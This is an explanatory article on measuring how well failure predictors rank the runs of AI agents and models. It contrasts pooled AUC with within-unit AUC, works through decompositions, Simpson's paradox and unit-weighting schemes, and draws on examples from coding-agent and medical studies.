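# Within-unit and pooled discrimination in predicting the failures of AI systems

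## What is a failure predictor, and what does AUC measure?

Failure prediction means trying to tell, before anyone checks, which pieces of an AI system's work will turn out wrong. It matters most where errors are common and checking is slow or expensive. Both are true of agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven frameworks for building agents. An unsuccessful attempt can use a lot of time and money before anyone learns its outcome.

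One use of failure prediction is to stop a run that is going wrong. A coding agent that has misread a bug can go on editing files and running tests for a long time, and its owner pays for every step. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models to detect this. Their monitor runs at the fifth tool call and at every third call after it. It takes the agent's last three actions and their results and returns a number between 0 and 1. The run ends if that number reaches a preset limit. On 425 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the monitor ended about 5% of the runs that would have failed and about 1% of those that would have succeeded. *BAGEN* (2026) calls it a false abort when a stopping rule ends a run that would have succeeded, and a false continue when it lets a run that will fail go on. Other monitors use the model's internal activations.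 Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, fit simple linear classifiers to these activations and abort runs within the first few rounds.

A failure predictor can flag doubtful answers even when no agent is involved. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, put 172 questions from Spain's specialist-training examinations to models that return a probability with the option they select. They tested a rule that keeps an answer if its probability is at least 0.90 and otherwise defers to a rheumatologist. On the Spanish version, the rule deferred 42 answers from a model called Jev, including 10 of its 12 errors (the counts follow from the percentages in the paper). It deferred 37 answers from GPT-6 Luna, including three of its four errors, so a reviewer would also read 34 correct answers. Where reviewers are scarce,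 the score can instead determine which answers they check first. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes an enterprise helpdesk with thousands of queries a day, where staff start with the lowest-confidence responses.

A predictor could also warn a customer that a particular output needs checking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount the case of a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could claim the discount after travelling, with no sign that the answer was uncertain. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues think that a systematic evaluation of the chatbot's confidence would have exposed such failures. That may be so, but finding that the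 chatbot was overconfident in general would not have warned this man that his answer needed checking.

### Runs, units and scores

A *run* is one attempt, answer or session of an AI system that ends in a recorded success or failure. *Failure* is whatever the record counts as failure, such as software tests that do not pass, a chosen option that differs from the answer key, or a refund that breaks the airline's policy. The record can be wrong. Twenty-four of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, contained errors such as faulty reference answers, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. An agent that is justifiably confident in a correct solution will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

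A *failure predictor* is a rule or model that gives each run a score, with higher scores meaning a greater expected risk of failure. The score can come from the task description before the run starts, from the transcript midway, or from the AI system's stated confidence at the end. It need not be a probability. Many papers score confidence in success instead, but reversing both the scores and the outcomes leaves the arithmetic below unchanged.

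A *unit* is whatever stays fixed while runs repeat, such as a task, a question, a user or a deployment. For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues define a unit as a pair of one model and one task, so the same bug given to two models makes two units. Statisticians call several recorded runs of one unit *repeated measures*. Repeats often have different outcomes, even when the model has no deliberate randomness in its output. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the setting that controls this randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, which they attributed to factors such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Repeats also provide less new evidence than new questions would. Madrid-García and colleagues sent every request three times and treated the repeats as paired observations of the same items, not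 as independent samples.

### Discrimination, calibration and accuracy

In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a software team uses a coding agent that reviews proposed changes and attaches a confidence to each bug it reports. The team blocks every change with a bug reported at above 85% confidence, and finds after a month that the reports at 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. The agent's *calibration* is poor because its stated probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. Suppose the team then corrects the probabilities so that they match on average, but the corrected agent gives about 70% to every report, whether the bug is real or a false alarm. The agent is now well calibrated, but its scores don't help the team decide which reports to trust. The scores lack *discrimination*, which for a failure predictor is the extent to which failures get higher scores than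 successes.

Accuracy at a threshold is a different measure from AUC. It is the share of runs for which prediction and outcome agree when every run scoring at or above a chosen cut-off is treated as a predicted failure. Accuracy can make a predictor look better than it is when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail, a rule that always predicts success is right 95% of the time, even though it does not rank the runs.

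Accuracy can also hide a signal. In the test by Liang and colleagues, 306 of the 425 runs succeeded, so a monitor that never stops a run would be correct on 72.0% of them. The trained monitor, at its chosen threshold, was correct on 72.7%. Judged by accuracy, it had learned almost nothing, but it gave failed runs higher scores than successful ones more often than not.

### Counting AUC by hand

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, also written AUROC. Take every pair of runs that consists of one failure and one success. A pair earns 1 if the failed run has the higher score, ½ if the two scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average over all such pairs:

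AUC = (pairs with the failure on top + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of failures × number of successes)

Here are five invented runs.

| Run | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.8 |
| B | succeeded | 0.6 |
| C | failed | 0.4 |
| D | succeeded | 0.4 |
| E | succeeded | 0.1 |

The two failures (A and C) and three successes (B, D and E) form six pairs. Run A scores above B, D and E, which gives 3 points. Run C scores below B (0), ties with D (½) and scores above E (1). The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the AUC is 0.75. Pairs of two failures or two successes are not counted. If we draw one failed and one successful run at random and break ties with a coin toss, the failed run ranks higher 75% of the time.

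The half point for ties can change the result substantially. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include it in their definition in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, but the formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence. Under that formula, the five runs above score 4/6, or about 0.67, and an agent that reports 70% confidence for every run scores 0, as if it had been more confident in every failure than in every success.

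With the half point, the agent that gives 70% every time gets an AUC of exactly 0.5, because all its pairs are ties. Random scores also give 0.5 on average, since the failed run in any pair is as likely to have the higher score as the successful one. An AUC of 0.5 therefore means chance performance whether 2% or 80% of runs fail. In a small sample, though, random scores can give an AUC far from 0.5. With two failures and three successes, they reach 5/6 or higher one time in five. An AUC well below 0.5 on plenty of data means that successful runs tend to score higher than failed ones, and reversing the scores gives 1 minus the old AUC.

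Computing the AUC requires no cut-off. For the five runs, a cut-off of 0.7 gives an accuracy of 4/5 and a cut-off of 0.5 gives 3/5, but the AUC is 0.75 either way. AUC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged, with one point for each possible cut-off. Liang and colleagues used some of their runs to set a stopping limit. They include these runs when they compute the AUC, because it involves no limit, and exclude them when they judge the stopping rule.

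For the same reason, the AUC does not determine what a predictor will do at any particular limit. Liang and colleagues also tried general-purpose models as judges of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of these judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, had the same AUC of 0.602, averaged over groups of checks at similar accumulated cost. At its own limit, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped three runs that would have succeeded and none that would have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped eight that would have succeeded and three that would have failed.

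The AUC is also unaffected by calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100. Even a patient at extreme risk then appears safe, but the AUC doesn't change. The paper also evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, it had an AUC of 0.91. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied, and at the recommended threshold of 10% it classified 79% of the women correctly. Rescaling the probabilities to fit the data improved calibration but left the AUC unchanged, because the order stayed the same. Accuracy at the 10% threshold got markedly worse, because more women with benign tumours now crossed it.

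AI agents show a similar split between calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

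### The unit follows from the question

The AUC compares runs in pairs, one failure and one success, so its value depends on which pairs are included. A *pooled AUC* includes all failure-success pairs, while a *within-unit AUC* includes only pairs whose two runs come from the same unit. Which one is relevant depends on the question being asked.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe two bug-fixing tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent and model attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. One number for each task is enough to predict which task the agent will fail. But an engineer watching the fourth attempt at the easier task wants to know whether that attempt will fail, and so needs a way to tell the one failed attempt from the nine successful ones.

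The unit can also be a question. Zhou and colleagues study how well the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words indicate a correct answer. They distinguish between identifying the questions a model tends to get right and identifying the correct responses to a single question. A teacher deciding which exam topics to keep away from a chatbot needs to compare questions, while choosing which of ten responses to a physics problem to return requires comparing responses to the same question.

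When the unit is a user, the airline may want to know which customers get bad answers most often, perhaps because they write in a language that the chatbot handles poorly. The man with a funeral to attend wants to know whether the answer on his screen is bad, so it is more useful for him to compare it with other answers he has received.

When a team installs the code-reviewing agent on its own software, that installation is a deployment. A vendor with two hundred such teams may ask which deployments produce the most false alarms, while a single team wants to know which of this week's reports are false alarms.

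A single run can belong to several units. A chat with an airline's agent, for example, can be grouped with other chats about the same kind of request, from the same customer, or in the same deployment. The analyst has to decide which of these units to hold fixed before computing anything.

Measuring within-unit discrimination also requires data with more than one run per unit. Madrid-García and colleagues base their main analysis on the first of their three runs, so each question contributes one answer, and their AUC of 0.904 for Jev in Spanish compares only answers to different questions. Liang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.642 for their monitor at the fifth tool call on SWE-bench Verified, from one run per task. Neither AUC compares runs from the same unit, so neither measures whether the score would pick out the bad attempt among several at one task.

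## Why can a predictor that never sees the current run score above 0.9?

The two Django tasks show how this happens. One of ten attempts failed at django-10914, and nine of ten failed at django-10973. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate as a score, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. This predictor is *run-blind*, meaning that it uses only information available before the run starts, so every run of a unit gets the same score. Yet Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that its pooled AUC over the 20 runs is 0.900.

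Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs, which fall into four groups.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Failed run's score vs successful run's | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9 vs 0.1 | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.1 vs 0.1 | 4.5 |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.9 vs 0.9 | 4.5 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 vs 0.9 | 0 |

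The predictor orders 81 of the 100 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the pooled AUC is 90/100, or 0.90. The 18 ties are exactly the pairs whose two runs come from the same task, so the within-unit AUC is 9/18, or 0.50.

### Splitting the pooled AUC in two

The same bookkeeping works for any data. Every failure-success pair has its two runs either in one unit or in two different units. Let *w*, the *same-unit pair share*, be the fraction of all pairs that come from one unit. If unit u has f_u failures and s_u successes, and the whole data set has F failures and S successes, then

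w = (sum of f_u × s_u over all units) ÷ (F × S)

The pooled AUC is the total number of points divided by the total number of pairs. The same-unit pairs contribute their number times the within-unit AUC. The remaining pairs contribute their number times the *cross-unit AUC*, which is the AUC over only those pairs whose runs come from different units. Dividing both contributions by F × S gives

pooled AUC = w × within-unit AUC + (1 − w) × cross-unit AUC

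In the Django example, w is 18/100 and the cross-unit AUC is 81/82, or about 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90, as before. The formula holds however the scores are produced, even with ties, as long as each tie counts as half a point.

Researchers in other fields have derived the same identity. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, wrote the AUC as a weighted sum of within-group and cross-group terms. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, present the identity as a check on credit and fraud models, and believe theirs is the first formal decomposition of this kind, although the 2019 paper precedes it. Unlike the formula above, both papers keep a separate AUC for each combination of groups, because the cross-unit AUC is an average and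 can hide large differences.

Kallus and Zhou found such a difference in data on COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a model whose higher scores meant a lower expected risk. A white defendant who did not reoffend outranked a Black defendant who committed a violent offence 81.3% of the time, while a Black defendant who did not reoffend outranked a white defendant who committed a violent offence 60.4% of the time. The within-group AUCs could not have revealed this gap. They were 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which might suggest that the model served Black defendants slightly better. The cross-unit part is therefore not just a nuisance to be removed.

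### Why the same-unit share is so small

With only two units, same-unit pairs can make up a large share of all pairs. That share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of units, and in a benchmark the units are hundreds or thousands of tasks.

To see why, suppose there are U units with n attempts each. Let p_u be the failure rate of unit u and p the average of these rates. Unit u has n × p_u failures and n × (1 − p_u) successes, hence n² × p_u(1 − p_u) same-unit pairs. The total number of pairs is n²U² × p(1 − p). Therefore

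w = (average of p_u(1 − p_u)) ÷ (U × p(1 − p))

The average of p_u(1 − p_u) equals p(1 − p) − V, where V is the variance of the failure rates across units. If we record each failure as 1 and each success as 0, the variance of all the outcomes together is p(1 − p). The fraction of it that lies between units is ρ = V ÷ p(1 − p), and substituting this gives

w = (1 − ρ) ÷ U

For the two Django tasks, V is 0.16 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. So ρ is 0.64, and w is 0.36/2 = 0.18.

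If a benchmark had 250 tasks like django-10914 and 250 like django-10973, ρ would not change and the run-blind predictor's pooled AUC would still be exactly 0.90. But w would fall to 0.36/500, or 0.00072. Almost all the ties would then come from pairs of different tasks with the same failure rate.

A real collection comes out very close to this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report w = 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ for 500 bug-fixing tasks that one model attempted ten times each, which by the formula means that ρ was about 0.66. For another collection, with 6,306 tasks, they report 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. The second share is 20 times smaller. The larger number of tasks accounts for a factor of nearly 13, and the rest implies that more of the variance lay between tasks. (The formula is only approximate for this collection, which had 67,074 runs, or between ten and eleven per task on average.)

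The ρ in the formula refers to observed failure rates, including their chance variation, as a third collection shows. It covers 17 models and has 2,269 units, most with three runs. The paper estimates that about 70% of outcome variance is between units. Using that as ρ gives w = 0.30/2,269, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, but the reported value is 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. The two differ because the paper corrects its variance estimate for chance, which makes rates observed over so few runs vary more than the underlying ones. Undoing the correction multiplies 1 − ρ by (1 − 1/n), here 2/3, which gives 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

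At such values, the within-unit AUC has almost no direct effect on the pooled AUC. In the 500-task collection, raising the within-unit AUC from 0.5 to 1 without changing any comparison between tasks would add 0.00034 to the pooled AUC, which is too small to show up after rounding in most papers.

Signs of failure in the run itself can also raise the pooled AUC, because a sign that works on every task helps with cross-unit pairs too. In the example of the 500 imaginary tasks, adding 0.01 to the score of every run that is going to fail breaks all the ties in the right direction, including those between different tasks, and raises the pooled AUC from 0.90 to 0.99. But a pooled AUC of 0.99 doesn't establish that a predictor uses such signs. If half the tasks failed 1% of the time and the other half 99%, a run-blind predictor would also reach 0.99, with a within-unit AUC of 0.50.

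When each unit has only one run, every observed failure rate is 0 or 1. All the variance then lies between units, so ρ is 1 and w is 0. The within-unit part drops out of the formula, and reweighting the data cannot restore it. Bulut (2026) makes this point in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* about *probes*, classifiers that predict from internal activations whether an answer will be correct. Bulut writes that with one attempt per problem, a pooled AUC, however high, does not by itself show that the probe has information about the attempt. The only remaining test is whether the activations improve on a predictor that has only the question.

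### How well run-blind predictors do on real data

The Django predictor scores each run by its task's failure rate, which includes the outcome of that run. If we leave that run out and use the task's other nine, the failed run on django-10914 gets a score of 0, because the other nine all succeeded, while each successful run gets 1/9. On django-10973, each failed run gets 8/9 and the successful one gets 1. The predictor still orders the same 81 pairs correctly, but every former tie is now an error, so the pooled AUC falls to 0.81.

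Including the current run can inflate the AUC, but on larger data sets the AUC can stay above 0.9 without it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues left out the current run when they analyzed 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on bug-fixing tasks, and the pooled AUC was 0.945. On the collection with 6,306 tasks, it was 0.974. The number of runs per unit also matters. For τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, they had about four runs per unit and split the data by domain, model and agent configuration. Across 18 such groups, the median AUC was 0.954 when they used all of a unit's runs and 0.855 when they left out the current run.

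Even one other attempt at a problem can help a lot in predicting whether the current one succeeds. Bulut took 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written to 91,573 mathematics problems. He predicted whether each was correct from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without using the text of the problem or the solution. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. The pooled AUC was 0.873. On 64 multiple-choice science questions, with 256 answers each from a Llama model, the same method gave 0.917.

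All these predictors need earlier outcomes from the same unit. Without them, run-blind prediction is harder, and the results depend heavily on what other information is available. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got pooled AUCs of only 0.598 and 0.616 on two collections using just the text of the bug report and the name of the software project. On the collection with 17 models, the benchmark's own difficulty labels and subject areas gave 0.826. The name of the model gave 0.568, and adding it to the task information raised the AUC only to 0.845, so most of the useful run-blind information there came from the task. They also cite work by Ge and colleagues, who reached 0.841 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified using task features. A monitor should have to beat these figures, rather than 0.5, before anyone credits it with detecting that a run has gone wrong.

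### The opposite error

A low pooled AUC can be just as misleading as a high one. For example, suppose two invented units have ten runs each. Unit A has nine failures, each scored 0.3, and one success scored 0.2. Unit B has one failure scored 0.9 and nine successes, each scored 0.8. Every failure scores higher than every success in the same unit, so the AUC within each unit is 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.19.

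Within each unit, every failure scores above every success, so all 18 same-unit pairs are correct and the within-unit AUC is 1.00. Across the units, the nine failures from A score below the nine successes from B, so those 81 pairs are wrong. The only correct cross-unit pair is the failure from B and the success from A. The cross-unit AUC is therefore 1/82, and the pooled AUC is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 1/82 = 0.19. Anyone who saw only the pooled AUC would think the scores pointed the wrong way, and might reverse them. Reversing them would raise the pooled AUC to 0.81 but reduce the within-unit AUC to zero.

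A predictor that only measured run length could produce scores like these. Unit B might be a long task that the agent can manage and unit A a short one it rarely gets right, with failed runs taking slightly longer than successful ones on both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe a related effect in 9,374 real coding-agent runs examined by Mehtiyev and Assunção. Failed runs were longer than successful ones from the same agent, but the relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task.

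In the invented example, subtracting each unit's average score from the scores of its runs puts all ten failures above zero and all ten successes below it, so the pooled AUC rises to 1.00. But this requires knowing what scores are normal for the unit, which nobody knows for a new task.

### Simpson's paradox

Both examples are forms of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two quantities appears, disappears or reverses when we divide a population into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) distinguishes several varieties, including Yule's association paradox, in which two quantities are associated in the whole population but not within any group. For instance, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache, but not if we compare only people who drank the same amount the night before. The Django predictor is another example,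 with runs grouped by task instead of people grouped by how much they drank.

The invented units A and B show *association reversal*, where the trend within every group is the opposite of the overall trend. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Italy had a higher death rate among confirmed cases than China, but China had the higher rate within every age group.

It is a known theorem that, for data in two groups with two possible values for each quantity, a reversal can occur only if the grouping is related to both quantities. In the Django case, the task is related to the score, since one task gets 0.1 and the other 0.9, and to the outcome, since one task fails far more often.

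The effect also occurs in data that involve no AI or tasks. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) demonstrates it with points scattered over a square. The points are denser in one part of the square than in the other, but have no pattern within either part. Using a point's horizontal position as the score gives an AUC of 0.73 for the whole square, because the position helps distinguish the dense part from the sparse one. Within the two parts, the AUCs are 0.47 and 0.50.

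### Population and personalized AUCs

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they take several measurements from each patient. *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve* (Michael and Tian) defines one AUC for comparisons within a patient and another for comparisons between patients. The *personalized AUC* is the average of each patient's own AUC, so it is a within-unit AUC in which every patient counts equally. The *population AUC* compares measurements from different patients and corresponds to the cross-unit AUC. An older method, by Obuchowski, also includes pairs from the same patient, as the pooled AUC does. The difference between Obuchowski's AUC and the population AUC shrinks to zero as the number of patients grows, for the same reason that w does.

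Michael and Tian use a simple model to explain when the two AUCs diverge. (Their cases and controls are failures and successes here.) A score is the sum of an effect shared by all runs of a unit, an effect specific to the run, and a fixed amount added only for failures. The shared effect cancels when we compare two runs of one unit, so the personalized AUC depends only on how large the fixed amount is relative to the variation in the run-specific effects. The shared effect remains when we compare runs from different units, and it can change the pooled AUC in two ways.

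If it varies a lot but has nothing to do with how often a unit fails, it acts as noise and pulls the population AUC towards 0.5. Suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, that failures score higher by an amount Δ on average, and that any two scores from the same unit have correlation r. Then

population AUC = Φ(Δ ÷ √2)

personalized AUC = Φ(Δ ÷ √(2(1 − r)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 0.36 and r = 0.96, the population AUC is 0.60 and the personalized AUC is about 0.90. A predictor like this would look mediocre in a pooled evaluation and still be very good at picking out the bad run of a given task.

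If the shared effect is instead higher in units that fail more often, it raises the population AUC, even if the scores reveal nothing about individual runs. The Django predictor consists only of such an effect. Michael and Tian also prove that if every unit has the same number of failures and the same number of successes, and there are no ties, a personalized AUC of 0.5 restricts the population AUC to between 1/8 and 7/8. The restriction is much tighter for a run-blind predictor. When two units have equal counts but different scores, the failures in the higher-scoring unit outrank the successes in the other, but its successes outrank the other's failures in equally many pairs, so the cross-unit AUC is exactly 0.5. A run-blind predictor can therefore score above 0.9 only where some units fail more often than others.

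The same theorem applies to the reversed example. If every unit had the same counts of failures and successes and there were no ties, a personalized AUC of 1 would mean a population AUC of at least 0.5. The population AUC could drop to 0.19 only because unit A failed nine times in ten and unit B failed once in ten.

Choosing between the two AUCs requires knowing how the data arose, because the same two values can arise for different reasons. Michael and Tian give two medical cases in which the population AUC is high and the personalized AUC is 0.5. In one, the shared effect is a patient's viral load, a real sign of HIV infection, and the differences between that patient's measurements are instrument error. The personalized AUC would make this useful test look worthless. In the other, the shared effect is the dose of a drug that may not work, and doctors give higher doses to sicker patients.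 Here the population AUC reflects the doctors' choices, and it would be a mistake to read it as an effect of the drug.

In real data the gap is often modest. Michael and Tian compared the length of police stops between Black suspects and others, using 54,587 stops in New York City with the precinct as the unit. The population AUC was 0.46 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.47), so stops of Black suspects tended to be slightly shorter across the city. The personalized AUC was 0.50 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.53), which showed no sign of a difference within the typical precinct.

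## How is within-unit AUC computed, and how precisely?

A within-unit AUC requires repeated runs, a score for each run and a rule for combining the units. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use the procedure below for coding agents, and so, with small differences, do Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*

1. Fix the unit, for example one model attempting one task.
2. Score every run with a predictor that has not trained on any run of the same unit.
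3. Keep only the mixed units, because a unit whose runs all failed or all succeeded has no failure-success pairs.
4. Compute each mixed unit's AUC from its own pairs, with half a point for a tie.
5. Average these AUCs over the units.

Analysts usually carry out step 2 by cross-validation. They divide the runs into several parts, called folds, train the predictor on all folds but one, score the runs in the remaining fold, and repeat until every run has a score. All runs of a unit must go into the same fold. Otherwise the predictor can learn how often a task fails from some attempts at it and use this to score the others. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues keep all attempts at a task together, even those by different models. Srinivasan and colleagues keep all tasks from one code repository together, so their predictors score only runs on software that was not in the training data.

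Step 5 leaves open how much each unit should count.

### Weighting the units

Suppose a predictor has an AUC of 1.0 on unit A, 0.6 on unit B and 0.5 on unit C. Unit A has one failure and one success, so its perfect AUC comes from a single pair. Unit B has five of each, which makes 25 pairs, and unit C has ten failures and 30 successes, which makes 300.

| Weight given to a unit | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average AUC |
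|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 0.3% | 8% | 92% | 0.51 |
| Number of runs | 4% | 19% | 77% | 0.54 |
| Inverse variance | 3% | 23% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Number of failures | 6% | 31% | 63% | 0.56 |
| Random effects | 5% | 30% | 65% | 0.56 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.70 |

With *pair weighting*, the average is the chance that the failed run has the higher score in a pair drawn at random from all 326 same-unit pairs. This is the within-unit term in the decomposition of the pooled AUC, and both coding-agent studies use it for their main results. But the number of pairs in a unit grows with the square of its number of runs, so a few units with many runs can dominate the average. Even among units with ten runs each, one with five failures has 25 pairs, while one with a single failure has nine.

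*Equal weighting* gives the expected AUC for a mixed unit drawn at random. It suits a company that wants its monitor to work for the typical customer, however often each customer uses the product. Michael and Tian weight patients this way in their personalized AUC. However, small units can make the average very noisy. If the single pair in unit A had been ranked incorrectly, the equally weighted average would have been 0.37 instead of 0.70, while the pair-weighted average would still have been 0.51.

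Weighting by failures is right for asking how often the predictor would have ranked a run that failed as more likely to fail than a successful run of the same unit. Weighting by runs averages the units' AUCs in proportion to their number of runs, so a customer with twice as many sessions counts twice as much.

*Inverse-variance weighting* comes from meta-analysis, the statistics of combining studies. It assumes that all units have the same true AUC, and if they do, it gives the most precise estimate of that value. If the true AUCs differ, it gives an average whose weights reflect how much data each unit has. The usual estimates of each unit's variance can fail in small units, where an observed AUC of 1.0 makes the estimated variance zero and the weight infinite. The weights in the table are instead based on the variance that each unit's AUC would have if the scores were random.

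*Random-effects meta-analysis* assumes that the units' true AUCs vary around a mean with standard deviation τ, rather than all being equal. It weights each unit by 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the sampling variance of that unit's AUC. (The table uses an assumed τ of 0.1.) When τ is large compared with the sampling error, the weights are nearly equal. The method estimates both τ and the mean AUC in the population that the units came from.

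In the coding-agent studies, the choice of weighting has made little difference. Srinivasan and colleagues got identical results for one of their monitors with pair weighting and equal weighting, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found no material change at early points in a run. Bulut tested a probe on 22 mathematics problems with 256 answers each. Its within-problem AUC was 0.496 with failure weighting, which Bulut had chosen in advance, and 0.515 with pair weighting, neither distinguishable from 0.5. Similar results are expected when most units have an AUC near 0.5, because any weighted average of them will also be near 0.5. Weighting matters when the predictor works much better on some units than on others.

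### The CRASH trial

The CRASH trial tested a steroid treatment for head injury in hospitals around the world. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) used its records of 2,081 patients from 35 European centres, 553 of whom died, to predict death within six months from age, motor response and pupil reactions. The paper argues that the model should be judged on comparisons within centres, because doctors choose whom to treat from among the patients in their own centre.

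The study computed a *c-index* for each centre, which extends the AUC to outcomes that occur at different times. The c-index was 0.80 over all patients together, and the middle half of the centres had values from 0.70 to 0.81. The study then averaged the centres' values in eight ways. Equal weighting gave 0.75 and inverse-variance weighting gave 0.84, so whether the model did worse or better within centres than overall depended on the weights.

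A few centres were responsible for much of this. One had 494 of the 2,081 patients, and another had 107 of the 553 deaths. Inverse-variance weighting also raised the average by giving a lot of influence to a centre with few patients but a very small estimated error.

The paper estimates that about 76% of the variation between the centres' c-indexes reflected real differences, and it recommends random-effects meta-analysis for such data. This gave a mean of 0.77 and a τ of 0.085. It also gave a 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the true c-index of another centre should lie:

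mean ± t × √(τ² + squared standard error of the mean)

Here t is a multiplier of about 2.03 for 35 centres, and the interval ran from 0.60 to 0.95. Adding centres would reduce the standard error of the mean but not τ, so the interval for the next hospital would stay wide even with a very large trial.

Small centres pose another problem, because luck alone can make their c-indexes very high or very low. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (2019), van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues proposed calculating each centre's c-index from recalibrated risks instead of counting its pairs. They fit one regression of deaths on predicted risk to all centres together, with a separate intercept and slope for each centre. The regression pulls these towards the average, more strongly for centres with little data. The fitted values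 give every patient a recalibrated risk, and the method then computes the c-index that each centre would be expected to have if these risks were correct.

In 2,000 simulations of 40 centres with 200 patients each, the typical error (root mean squared) fell from 0.047 with the ordinary c-index to 0.028 with the new measure. However, the new measure was biased towards the average. In the centre with the lowest true c-index, 0.664, it was too high by 0.051 on average, and its typical error was slightly larger than that of the ordinary c-index. If a vendor used this method to find the deployments where its monitor works badly, the estimates for those deployments would be pulled closer to the rest.

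The method could work for AI systems if the log-odds of failure rise roughly linearly with the predictor's score. With only a few runs per unit, the regression slope can reflect differences between units. Subtracting each unit's average score first would prevent this.

### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Medical statisticians have another way to compute the same kind of average. *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009) proposed the *covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, or AROC, for tests whose results depend on something besides the disease. The paper's example is prostate-specific antigen, a marker for prostate cancer, adjusted for the patient's age. For failure prediction, the covariate to adjust for is the unit.

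An ordinary ROC curve applies the same cut-off to every unit. The AROC uses a different cut-off in each unit, chosen so that the same share of successes is wrongly flagged in every unit. The curve's height at 10%, for example, is the share of all failures flagged when each unit's cut-off wrongly flags 10% of its successes. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for such curves, explains the AROC this way.

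Percentiles lead to the same curve. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis*, replace the score of each diseased patient with its percentile among the healthy. To adjust for the unit, we can replace each failed run's score with the share of successes in the same unit that score lower, counting ties as half. The average of these percentiles in one unit is that unit's AUC, A_u. Averaging over all failures in the mixed units, where unit u has P_u of them, gives the area under the AROC:

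area = (sum of P_u × A_u) ÷ (sum of P_u)

This is weighting by failures, which gave 0.56 in the example with three units. It agrees with the general definition in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020), where the AROC averages the curves for each covariate value, weighted by how common that value is among the diseased. The weighting Bulut chose in advance therefore gives the area under an AROC adjusted for the problem.

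When every unit has the same ROC curve, the weights make no difference, and Janes and Pepe note that the AROC is that common curve. The pooled curve can still differ from it. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) explains that the pooled curve uses one cut-off for all units, so the share of successes wrongly flagged can differ between units.

The AROC can change when an analyst predicts success instead of failure, because units are then weighted by their successes instead of their failures. In the example, the average falls from 0.56 to 0.53. Reversing the scores and outcomes together doesn't change an ordinary AUC or the pair-weighted average, which is 0.51 either way.

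Separate cut-offs also have the same limitation as subtracting each unit's average score: nobody can set them for a new task.
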